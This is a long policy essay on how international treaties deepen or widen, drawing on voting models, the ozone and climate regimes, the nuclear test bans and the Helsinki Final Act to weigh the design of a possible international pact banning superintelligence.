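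A veto is also less useful to a government that stands alone. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious member in European talks on pollution from large power stations and other plants. The decision needed unanimity, but the other governments compensated Britain's former allies, and Britain eventually gave way.

A survival pact with strict limits could benefit from the same inertia. If repealing a limit required every member's consent, the member most afraid of AI could keep it in force. This works only while members stay in the pact. Hovi and Sprinz note that leaving an environmental treaty may do a member less harm than leaving the European Union.

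### Thirty-one states and a two-thirds rule

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, asked how an agreement develops as its members change. Their model ranks states from most to least cooperative. The members vote on one policy that binds them all, and changing it takes two-thirds of the votes.

With 31 states, changing the treaty takes 21 votes. Rank the states from most to least cooperative. Making the treaty stricter needs the support of the 21 most cooperative states, so the 21st can block it. Loosening it needs the 21 least cooperative, so the 11th can block that. Any level between what the 11th and 21st states want is therefore stable. The first treaty should be close to what the 16th state, in the middle, wants.

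Now suppose that all the states become more cooperative. The treaty does not change at first, because the 21st state still wants something milder. The members can make the treaty stricter only after that state wants terms as strict as the existing ones. From then on, the treaty's terms become stricter exactly as fast as the terms the 21st state wants.

An invented example shows how slow this can be. Say the treaty is about cutting pollution. The most cooperative state wants everyone to cut by 60%, the next by 58%, and so on down to the 31st, which wants no cut. Each year, every state's preferred cut rises by one percentage point. The last column of the table shows what happens if the 11 most cooperative states start alone, under the same two-thirds rule, and admit the other 20 in year 10.

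| Year | 11th state wants | 16th state wants | 21st state wants | Treaty if all 31 join at the start | Treaty if 11 start and 20 join in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 25% | 30% | 51% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first ten years every state becomes keener, but the treaty that included them all from the start stays at 30%. A frightening accident that made every state want 15 points more overnight would raise the treaty by only 5 points, because the 21st state would then want 35%.

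The small club does better because it agrees on a strict treaty before the reluctant states get a vote. By year 10 its cut has reached 56%. The 20 newcomers all want to loosen the treaty, but they are one vote short and need the 11th state, which won't go below 50%. The same 31 states, with the same wishes and the same voting rule, end up with a 50% cut instead of a 30% one. The founders could keep more of their 56% for longer by admitting the others in stages.

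At the start, however, the smaller treaty reduces total pollution less. If 11 of 31 equally large states cut by 50%, the total falls by about 18%, whereas if all 31 cut by 30%, it falls by 30%. The smaller treaty's advantage is also temporary in this example, because by year 30 the two treaties are equally strict and the members of both have to wait for the 21st state to agree. The newcomers also have to want to join. In year 10 the least cooperative state wants a cut of 10%, so it will accept one of 50% only if membership brings it something else, such as trade.

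### Do treaties that start small become deeper?

Downs and his co-authors argue that cooperation goes deeper when a small group of willing states starts an agreement and admits others later, and they offer the European Union and twenty environmental agreements as evidence. The European Community began with six members, partly because some other countries in western Europe were unwilling to integrate their economies as far. If those countries had helped to write the founding treaty, it would probably have been shallower. That can't be tested, though, and twenty agreements are a small sample. Governments that want deep cooperation may also choose to start with a small group, so their enthusiasm could explain the depth better than the order of admission does.

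In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) traces the supposed trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Many treaties set a different level for each member. He also doubts that voting is a good model, since a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign it.

In his own model, states bargain over a separate limit for each state. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five reduces total pollution from 6 units to about 2.2. A treaty that excludes the fifth state reduces it only to about 3.5, because that state still emits 2 units and three of the others cut less than they would have if it had joined. Even a modest cut by the biggest polluter benefits the others enough that they are willing to cut more in return.

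The fifth state would be slightly better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts. Gilligan assumes that one refusal stops the treaty for that round of talks, and the fifth state joins only for that reason. In practice, the others might go ahead without it.

Different limits for different members could help with some clauses of an AI agreement but not others. Members could easily contribute different numbers of inspectors or give up different amounts of computing power. But a ban on superintelligence would protect nobody if one member were allowed to build it, so the assumption of a single policy seems about right for that clause.

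The statistical evidence is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 global environmental treaties. Those with specific numerical targets had about 30% fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties, as the trade-off predicts. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, perhaps because many of them have little force. Treaties that promised help to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications. Part of that gap may exist because governments offer such help when they want nearly every country to join. Even so, it suggests that negotiators can often attract members without weakening the rules if they offer poorer countries something they want.

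Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied how the trade effects of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) changed as each institution grew. (By "widening" they mean adding members, not aims.) They estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged. In 1948, when the GATT had ten members by their count, the increase was roughly a fifth. By about 1964, with some 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically significant. For the WTO, the increase was nearly half in 1995, with 98 members, and had faded by about 2005, with 148. Using a second statistical method, they found a similar decline for the WTO but no effect of the GATT at any size.

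Bearce and colleagues blame consensus. Any GATT member could block a ruling against itself. Members also could not agree to forbid the other kinds of protection that governments could turn to after giving up tariffs. A large institution can still deepen its cooperation. The talks that created the WTO succeeded with around a hundred countries, but they took about eight years and ended only when the United States and the European Community used their power to close them.

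Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states have more varied preferences when they make their first joint trade deal, which discourages deep cooperation. They expect this trade-off between breadth and depth to be absent from follow-up deals. A survival pact on AI would be a first deal, so the trade-off may affect it more than later agreements.

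### A club of the keenest or of the most dangerous

The political scientist David Victor (2006) drew on Underdal's law in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* to recommend limiting the main climate agreements to the most important countries and giving them strong incentives not to defect. He also wanted more use of non-binding commitments, reviews and high-level conferences, which had worked well in cooperation over the North Sea. In *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, Victor (2016) wrote that the outcome of talks tends towards "the least ambitious actor who is allowed in the room". Governments that are unsure what they can deliver will promise little if the promise is binding, but they may accept a demanding goal if it is not.

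Victor's club differs from the one modelled by Downs and his co-authors, which begins with the most cooperative states. Victor warns that the countries most eager to cut emissions produce a small and shrinking share of them, while those whose emissions matter most are less motivated. A club of only the eager countries can therefore agree on excellent rules that cover just a small share of emissions.

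If twenty countries with no advanced AI companies agreed to ban superintelligence, the danger would be about the same as before, even if they all kept the ban perfectly. A pollution treaty among half the world's emitters does roughly half the good, but one uncontrolled superintelligence built outside the countries that signed a ban could be enough to kill everyone in them.

Scher and colleagues propose a club of the kind Victor recommends, led by the United States and China. Starting with two countries greatly reduces the number of vetoes. But the club needs both, so negotiators can't start with keener countries instead, and the less willing of the two sets the terms. These two governments may be among the least willing in the world because they have the most to give up.

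A club of pivotal countries would also have to deal with the countries outside it. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud computing. Members could also reserve the chips for countries that accept the rules, which might give outsiders a reason to join. A coalition without the main chip-producing countries would have much less to offer or withhold.

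Some groups in AI diplomacy started small. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the G7 and the OECD, two organisations of mostly rich countries, took up AI early and then opened their commitments to others. The Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process has grown to 54 states and the European Union. This growth in membership would support the argument for small clubs only if the commitments also became stricter than a larger founding group would have accepted.

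The case for starting small also assumes that states become more cooperative with time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives a reason to doubt this. Governments' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on how far the leading country is ahead of the next. If the gap closes, the leader may become keener on a pact just as its rival begins to think it could win. If the gap widens, the leader may lose interest altogether.

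In the 31-state example, the voting rule gives the treaty some protection if enthusiasm falls. If every state wanted one point less each year, the 30% treaty would still stand for ten years, until the 11th state was ready to loosen it. But a country that could win a race to superintelligence can withdraw instead of waiting for 20 others to vote with it.

Even if a small club grew as its founders hoped, the model of Downs and his co-authors would predict only stricter rules and more members, because it doesn't allow for new aims. A poor country that gladly accepted the ban but asked for a share of the gains from AI would count as very cooperative in the model. Founders who wanted to keep their pact narrow might still prefer to admit that country without a vote.

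## Why some modest treaties were strengthened and others stalled

In the 31-state model, a treaty gets stricter once enough of its members want stricter terms, but the model doesn't explain what would make them want this. The political scientist Oran Young (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, looked for an explanation in environmental treaties that began with easy commitments, only some of which became demanding. He describes the procedures that let members raise their commitments and the conditions that lead them to do so.

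### Procedures for raising commitments

Governments usually leave a treaty as it is until somebody forces a decision, because officials tend to move on to other problems once they have reached an agreement. A treaty could counter this with terms that tighten automatically, such as a further cut in pollution every five years unless the members vote against it. Young finds few international examples of such terms.

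A more common procedure lets members tighten a rule at a meeting without each state having to ratify the change. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, can change the detailed rules on pollution from ships this way. The changes bind every state that doesn't object within a set period, so a government can't delay the others by doing nothing.

Members can also strengthen a treaty by adding to a list of what it covers. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals began with twelve, known as the "dirty dozen", and a committee recommends others. Members have added chemicals several times, though Young says they have found the procedure difficult to use.

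Another approach is to start with a framework convention, which sets up meetings and general duties, and add protocols on particular subjects. By Young's count, the 1979 Geneva Convention on air pollution has led to seven protocols. The early ones dealt with pollutants such as sulphur and nitrogen, and later ones with heavy metals and other pollutants. Countries that were ready to act on sulphur didn't have to wait for agreement on everything else. Bayer's optional protocols for AI would work similarly, but they would add new aims, whereas most of the Geneva protocols added pollutants.

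Finally, richer members can pay poorer ones to accept stricter rules.

Even a good procedure for strengthening a treaty works only if the members want to use it. The whaling convention of 1946 let its members set quotas, and at first they set them high to avoid a fight with the main whaling states. They lowered the quotas over the years and in 1982 set them all to zero, supposedly for ten years. Many of the votes for zero quotas came from countries that had little to lose, such as the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, which no longer had active whaling industries. Since then, nobody has assembled the three-quarters majority needed to replace the ban.

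### Ozone

The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its members to do little more than cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. It did not require them to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the layer. The convention took effect on 22 September 1988. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* records that 43 countries and the European Economic Community had ratified it by the members' first meeting.

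In the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In London in June 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. An encyclopedia article, *Montreal Protocol*, lists 198 parties and revisions in eight separate years between 1990 and 2018. The protocol now covers almost 100 chemicals. Most of these changes deepened the treaty, since the earlier dates and most of the added chemicals served its original aim.

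Under the protocol, an adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list, while an amendment adds new chemicals or duties and binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting adopted one of each, and a European Community decision reproduced by Lexaris says that only the amendment needed approval. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties.

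Young thinks several conditions worked together to make governments use these procedures:

- **Aligned interests.** Every country stood to lose if the ozone layer thinned, though some had more to lose than others.
- **Scientific alarm.** Reports in the mid-1980s on the likely effects on health, especially skin cancer, had a dramatic influence on the talks.
- **Industry support.** DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world market in ozone-depleting chemicals, came out in favour of phasing out many of them.
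- **Falling costs.** Producers found affordable substitutes for many uses, and some were cheaper than the chemicals they replaced.

The last two probably reinforced each other, because a company with a substitute to sell can gain from a ban on the old product. American law also helped. The United States carried out its ozone commitments much better than its climate ones, and *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022), a review of 147 articles, reports one explanation. Congress had written the ozone rules into the Clean Air Act in 1990, with large majorities from both parties, which made them less vulnerable to a change of president.

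The ozone treaty also gained members. The 1987 protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first. They saw little reason to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem rich countries had caused. If they had expanded their production of ozone-depleting chemicals, they could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

The London amendment of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay what it costs poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if more countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The amendment also changed the preamble to mention "the developmental needs of developing countries" (UNEP, *The London Amendment (1990)*, 1990). Under its new voting rule, if members can't reach consensus on an adjustment, it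 needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the others, which gave poorer members as a group a veto over stricter timetables.

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case so far of a narrow pact against a shared danger being expanded to address fairness, and the change took less than three years. Fairness was already on the agenda in 1987, though, when the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The fund agreed in 1990 is also limited, because it pays for what the ozone layer requires and not for schools or hospitals. The equivalent for AI would be paying poorer countries to comply with limits on chips, which is much less than giving them a share of AI's profits.

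Rich countries agreed to the fund mainly because they couldn't protect the ozone layer without China and India. A survival pact could widen in the same way if it needed the cooperation of countries that wanted something more. If a few governments could enforce it alone, they would have less reason to pay anybody.

The treaty widened again in 2016, when its members agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so an ozone treaty had begun to deal with climate change. Haas would have recognised this as spillover. The solution to ozone loss had made climate change worse, and the officials, companies and fund that had carried it out were well placed to deal with HFCs too.

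### Kyoto and Paris

Climate diplomacy also began with a framework convention, in 1992, followed by the Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997. The protocol set binding emissions limits only for rich countries, for 2008 to 2012. Victor argues that this could not have worked for long, because most of the growth in emissions came from the countries it left out.

Young writes that few if any governments were ready to raise their commitments when the first period ended. Canada had withdrawn, and Japan and Russia refused new targets. A smaller group agreed on a second round in December 2012, but it needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's members and took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A procedure like the ozone treaty's adjustments would have avoided the delay, though it wouldn't have made governments more willing to cut emissions.

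Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge and makes a new one every five years. A "global stocktake" reviews everyone's progress in between. Victor hoped governments would begin with what they knew they could deliver, gain confidence and then promise more, as they had in trade talks since the 1940s. He added that major cuts in emissions would eventually need a much more integrated treaty.

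Young was less hopeful. Nothing obliges a country to raise its pledge by any particular amount, and the pledges are hard to compare. In 2015 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. China promised that its emissions would peak by 2030 and that its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, would fall by 60–65% from its 2005 level. If an economy triples while its carbon intensity falls by 60%, its emissions still rise by 20%.

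Governments have raised their pledges since then, but the increase has nearly stopped. Young cited an estimate that the original pledges, if kept, would lead to about 3.5°C of warming. In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projected 2.6°C by 2100 if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The two estimates use different methods, so their difference is only a rough measure of progress. The 2026 projection was the same as before the latest round of pledges closed, and Climate Action Tracker describes overall action as having stalled for five years.

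Two UN reviews, which differ in coverage and method, also found that countries' pledges fall far short of what is needed. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, even if every country kept them. A cut of 45% would be needed to keep the overshoot of the 1.5°C limit as small as possible, with warming peaking at around 1.7–1.8°C. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* describes a separate review of 154 countries' plans, which found a cut of only 6% by 2035, or 9% if the countries also met their conditional targets.

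Commitments can also weaken. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, and a year later UNEP's projection had risen to 2.6°C. By then the United States had left the Paris Agreement for the second time. Its departure accounts for only part of the increase, since Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledges adds 0.06–0.07°C.

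The annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 failed to adopt its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They add that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

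A draft of that text, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), would have acknowledged that "the Paris Agreement is working", citing a fall in projected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C. People who hold the ceiling view warn about this kind of claim, though the agreement may well have helped.

The EU and its allies refused to endorse a minimal text, but they didn't get the stronger one. The conference also failed to agree on guidance for future pledges, and the issue goes back on the agenda of its next session. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. Countries that want to go further can evidently take some steps without the others.

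Climate talks have dealt with fairness since the 1992 convention, which assigned more responsibility to developed countries than to developing ones. Money has remained in dispute. In 2009 rich countries set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, but the Paris treaty gives no figure, and in Antalya governments could not decide on a target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change. So the broader climate agreement stalled, while the CFC treaty, which began more narrowly, grew. This is only weak evidence for starting narrow, because replacing fossil fuels is a far larger task than replacing CFCs.

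### The partial test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is closer to a survival agreement, because fear of nuclear war and radioactive fallout led bitter rivals to sign it. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

Governments carried out nearly 600 nuclear tests before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in August 1963, and more than 1,400 afterwards. The average rose from a little over 30 a year before the treaty to more than 40 a year between its signing and 1996. Most of the later tests were underground, although France and China, which never joined, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

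Critics argue that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prevented a full ban by removing the public's main reason to demand one. Fallout in milk and children's teeth had alarmed many parents who took little interest in nuclear strategy. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, fallout and protests declined, but weapons laboratories kept designing new warheads. The treaty's preamble promised further negotiations to end all tests permanently, but governments took 33 years to agree on a treaty that would do so.

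Defenders reply that nobody could have obtained a full ban in 1963. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or bombs, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. To win his military chiefs' support for even the partial treaty, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Senators who wanted that promise would probably have rejected a full ban, because it would have prohibited underground tests.

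The defenders seem right about 1963, but the critics have a better case about the following decades. Seismologists became much better at telling tests from earthquakes, which reduced the need for inspections. American, Soviet and British negotiators made considerable progress towards a full ban between 1977 and 1980, before relations between the superpowers worsened and the talks lapsed. A public as frightened as that of 1962 might have pushed the negotiators to finish. But the protests could have faded even without the 1963 treaty, as the Cuban missile crisis receded and activists turned to the Vietnam War.

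The treaty was also hard to amend. In January 1991 its members held a conference on turning it into a full ban, but any amendment needed the consent of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and the American government blocked the change.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, after non-nuclear states had pressed for it when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension. It has still not taken effect, because all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology must ratify it first. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but the United States and China have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has nevertheless had some influence. From 1999 to 2024, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion.

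The danger to the ozone layer stayed visible after the 1987 protocol. A hole kept appearing over Antarctica every spring, so people could hardly think the protocol had been enough. The test ban, by contrast, eased the problem that people noticed but left the arms race going. A pact on AI could do the same if it ended public accidents but let companies continue dangerous research out of sight.

### The cases compared

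The table gives rough scores for each treaty on the main procedures and conditions in Young's analysis.

| | Ozone | Kyoto | Paris | Partial test ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening without fresh ratification | Yes, for listed chemicals | No | Yes, each country sets its own pledge | No, and three states had vetoes |
| Added protocols or treaties | Yes | Paris replaced its approach | None with new targets | Yes, but the full ban is not in force |
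| Money for poorer members | Yes, from 1990 | Some | Some, with repeated disputes | None |
| Aligned interests | Mostly | Weakly | Partly | Partly |
| Falling costs | Yes | Slowly | Yes, for clean energy | Yes, for detecting tests |
| Industry support | Yes, including DuPont | Mostly opposed | Divided | Weapons laboratories opposed a full ban |
| Alarm after signing | High | Limited | Growing, but uneven | Lower |
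| Result | Deeper and wider | Stalled | Deeper at first, then nearly stalled | Full ban agreed after 33 years |

The Paris Agreement shows that making it easy to strengthen pledges isn't enough. Any government can raise its pledge without asking the others, but in the latest round hardly any raised it enough to matter. Cheaper technology hasn't led governments to promise much more so far either, although it may cut emissions faster than they have promised to. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025, and that emissions could be close to a peak.

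Young thought a severe shock, such as the disintegration of Greenland's ice sheet, might rescue the Paris Agreement. Nothing on that scale has happened, but Climate Action Tracker reports more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 and a catastrophe in Nepal that August. Most countries had already prepared their pledges by then, so the next round will show whether these events change anything.

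The four cases can't show which conditions matter most. The ozone treaty had nearly all of them, so its history would look much the same whether DuPont's support was essential or a minor help. Some supposed causes may also be effects. DuPont may have backed a phase-out partly because it expected governments to impose one anyway. Kalfagianni and Young accept that fitting institutions to particular problems may not produce rules that hold across many cases.

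These cases also cannot show how often modest treaties grow. Young calls failure common in environmental governance, and people study the ozone treaty because it succeeded. Suppose ten treaties are famous for growing from small beginnings. Their histories would be the same whether 20 treaties began small and half of them grew, or 200 began small and only one in twenty grew.

To find out why some modest treaties were strengthened and others stalled, researchers would have to list every modest treaty signed in, say, the 1970s, including forgotten ones. They would then have to record what each required at the start and 30 years later, counting new aims separately from stricter rules.

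## The Helsinki Final Act and the spread of human-rights commitments

The ozone treaty led to cooperation only on a related environmental problem. People who hope that an agreement between enemies can lead to much wider cooperation often cite the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments signed on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted it to confirm Europe's postwar borders, but within a year opponents of communist rule were quoting it against their own governments. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The Act is also an awkward example of a narrow agreement leading to a wider one, because its text included human rights from the start.

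### What Moscow wanted

Détente was the easing of tension between the Soviet bloc and the West that began in the late 1960s. In the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador to Poland, writes that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger combined détente with arms control and continued resistance to communist expansion. He thinks it was the best deal Moscow ever got from Washington. The Soviet Union gained recognition as a nuclear equal, some Western trade and credit, and tacit acceptance of its control over eastern Europe.

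Soviet leaders had been proposing a treaty or conference on European security since 1954. Hotta (2026), in *Towards a Pan-European Security*, traces the idea to their fear of Germany. The victors of 1945 had never agreed on a German peace treaty, and West Germany was about to rearm and join NATO, the Western military alliance. The proposals failed to prevent this, but Moscow and its allies kept renewing them. In March 1969 they dropped conditions that the West would never have accepted, such as excluding the United States. Moscow then suggested an agenda of only two items, a promise not to use force and better economic cooperation.

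The Kremlin's original aim was fairly close to an agreement on survival, with some trade added. Rivals would promise not to fight over existing frontiers and leave each other's political systems alone. Hotta concludes that the Kremlin at first wanted only a general declaration confirming the territorial and political situation in Europe.

The Soviet bloc gained much of what it wanted on borders without a conference. Between 1970 and 1973, West Germany, under Chancellor Willy Brandt, signed treaties with the Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, renouncing force and accepting the existing borders. Péter Bencsik argues in *CSCE, Helsinki* (Betekintő, 2025) that on frontiers the Soviet bloc got nothing at Helsinki beyond what these treaties had already given it.

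The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted the conference anyway. "If Helsinki is held, then I can die," he said. He had made peace central to his plan for restoring the regime's standing at home, and the conference was essential to that plan, as the historian Michael Cotey Morgan explains in a debate about his book on the Final Act (Zubok, Morgan and colleagues, *H-Diplo Roundtable XXI-21*, 2020).

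### The bargain of 1975

West European governments accepted the conference on condition that it also discussed human rights, culture, information and contacts between people. Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, describe how the negotiators, who met from 1973 to 1975, sorted these matters into "baskets":

- **Security.** Ten principles for relations between states, including inviolable frontiers, non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights.
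- **Economic cooperation.** Trade, industry, science and technology.
- **Humanitarian cooperation.** Travel, reuniting families, marriages between citizens of different countries, working conditions for journalists, and access to foreign newspapers, books and films.

The ten principles of the Final Act had equal weight, so a government could not claim that its sovereignty came before its citizens' rights. It could still cite the principle of non-intervention whenever a foreigner complained, and the Soviet bloc often did.

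The wording on frontiers took nearly a year. East Germany wanted them immutable. The Act calls them inviolable, but adds that states may change them peacefully and by agreement, as the two Germanies did when they united in 1990. For this reason Morgan, in *The Final Act* (2018), objects to the usual summary that the West recognised the frontiers and the Soviet Union promised human rights in return. He is right about the text, but Western governments still got the rights clauses by withholding agreement to something Brezhnev wanted.

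Bencsik reports that West Germany persuaded its allies to seek "freer" movement instead of free movement because it feared the Soviet bloc would otherwise take the subject off the agenda. In the Final Act, the participating governments promised to simplify exit procedures gradually and to lower passport and visa fees where necessary. These promises were not legally binding, but the Act scheduled a meeting two years later to review what each government had done.

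Soviet leaders saw some of the danger. According to Bencsik, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, hesitated until the diplomat Anatoly Kovalev won it over. The head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, supported Kovalev and thought the concessions should exist only on paper. Morgan calls this a calculated risk and says Brezhnev's circle expected to carry out only the parts of the Act that suited it.

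A rough calculation shows why signing could look sensible. Suppose the conference was worth 10 to Brezhnev, and keeping every promise about rights would have meant a loss of 50. If he saw a 10% chance that anybody could make him keep them, his expected loss was 5 and he should have signed. At 30%, the expected loss would have been 15 and he should have refused.

Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian who has studied the Soviet records, titled her essay on Soviet expectations "Unintended Consequences". The National Security Archive (2006), the research institute where she works, similarly reports that Brezhnev was deeply committed to the Helsinki talks but did not fully appreciate what the third basket might do for protest movements. He also believed he had an understanding with Washington that the Act meant fixed borders and no interference.

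### How people used the text

Soviet newspapers published the Act, so citizens could read what their government had promised. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a small group in the Moscow apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident. They formed what became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of violations and send it to the governments that had signed the Act. Three days later the KGB declared the group illegal.

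Activists in Lithuania, Ukraine and Georgia soon formed their own groups. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents issued Charter 77, a declaration that contrasted their government's promises with life in the country. The United States Congress had created a commission of six senators, six members of the House of Representatives and officials from three departments to monitor compliance with the Act.

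The KGB held back for about a year. The National Security Archive finds unusually few arrests of human-rights activists in 1975 and 1976, because Soviet leaders didn't want to damage détente or embarrass western Europe's communist parties. By 1977 the leaders saw the movement as a real danger and were gaining less from détente. The Bukovsky Archive's *Measures to halt Helsinki Groups* records that the party leadership approved measures against Orlov and three others that January. A court later sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Arrests rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983. The Moscow group had disbanded in 1982, when only three of its members were still free.

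The arrests also led people abroad to support the activists. Snyder (2009) describes in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* how Arthur Goldberg, who had led the American delegation at the first review meeting, encouraged private citizens to set up a monitoring group in New York, Helsinki Watch. The Ford Foundation gave the group $400,000 for its first two years, and it published detailed reports, many based on documents that activists had got out of eastern Europe. Its director, Jeri Laber, travelled there as a tourist, gave her occupation as "housewife" and kept her notes rolled up in her coat pockets.

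Laber wanted Americans to know the dissidents as individuals. The cover of one report showed two photographs of Orlov, smiling before his arrest in 1977 and weary in exile seven years later. Helsinki Watch's chairman, Robert Bernstein, noted the irony that nothing had drawn more attention to Soviet abuses than the persecution of the people reporting them. Helsinki Watch later grew into Human Rights Watch.

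The review meetings allowed this work to reach other governments. If the police in Kyiv arrested a member of the Ukrainian group, colleagues could pass the details to Helsinki Watch in New York, which could press an American diplomat to raise the case by name in front of the other 34 delegations. The Soviet delegate could refuse to discuss it, but would face the same question at the next meeting.

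At the first of these meetings, in Belgrade in 1977–78, the Soviet bloc mostly refused and the talks ended in stalemate. The Madrid meeting lasted from 1980 to 1983, with a long break after Poland's government imposed martial law. Bencsik says the bloc had to make significant concessions there. The delegates also scheduled further meetings on human rights, contacts between people and military security.

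Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union when the Vienna meeting opened in 1986. Private organisations could now attend, and the Soviet foreign minister startled Western delegates by offering to hold a human-rights conference in Moscow. Orlov's case came up in US-Soviet talks that year. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) includes the summary American officials prepared for President Reagan's national security adviser and a photograph from Orlov's visit to the White House that October. The Vienna meeting ended in January 1989 with a rule that entitled any government to ask another about a particular human-rights case and receive a reply.

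In November 1990 the same states adopted the Charter of Paris, which committed them to democracy as their only system of government. This went far beyond the Act of 1975, which had left each country free to choose its political system. But most of Europe's communist governments had already fallen, so the Charter was mainly a result of their fall.

### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Act gave opposition groups a common platform, changed what East and West argued about, and so contributed directly to the end of communism. Snyder (2011), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, gives much of the credit to the network of activists, who made human rights a central subject of diplomacy. Bloed (2023), reviewing Snyder's book, assumes that the conference played a role and reads Snyder as adding that the activists did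 too. Von Saal (2014), in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, finds that the rights clauses put the Kremlin under growing pressure to democratise.

Morgan thinks the Helsinki Final Act helped persuade some communist leaders to relax their controls, strengthened those who wanted bolder reforms, and supplied the principles for the 1990 settlement, but he denies that it caused the end of the Cold War.

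In his introduction to the H-Diplo roundtable, the historian Vladislav Zubok, who grew up under Soviet rule, calls the enthusiasm for such explanations "Helsinkiphilia". He doubts above all that private activists had much impact. He describes Gorbachev's leadership as "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and blames the rapid collapse on Gorbachev's misjudged reforms. Gottfried Niedhart, another contributor, suspects that Gorbachev was responding to a poor economy and a costly empire, and says the negotiations over German unity ended up being about cash.

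Edward Lucas, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2025), notes that by 1984 almost every notable Soviet dissident was in prison, in exile or dead. He thinks that queues, informers, resentment of Russian rule and pressure from Reagan and Margaret Thatcher did far more than Helsinki to bring down the Soviet system. The Kirk Center's *The Final Act*, a review of Morgan's book, likewise accuses Morgan of believing that ideas matter more than geopolitics.

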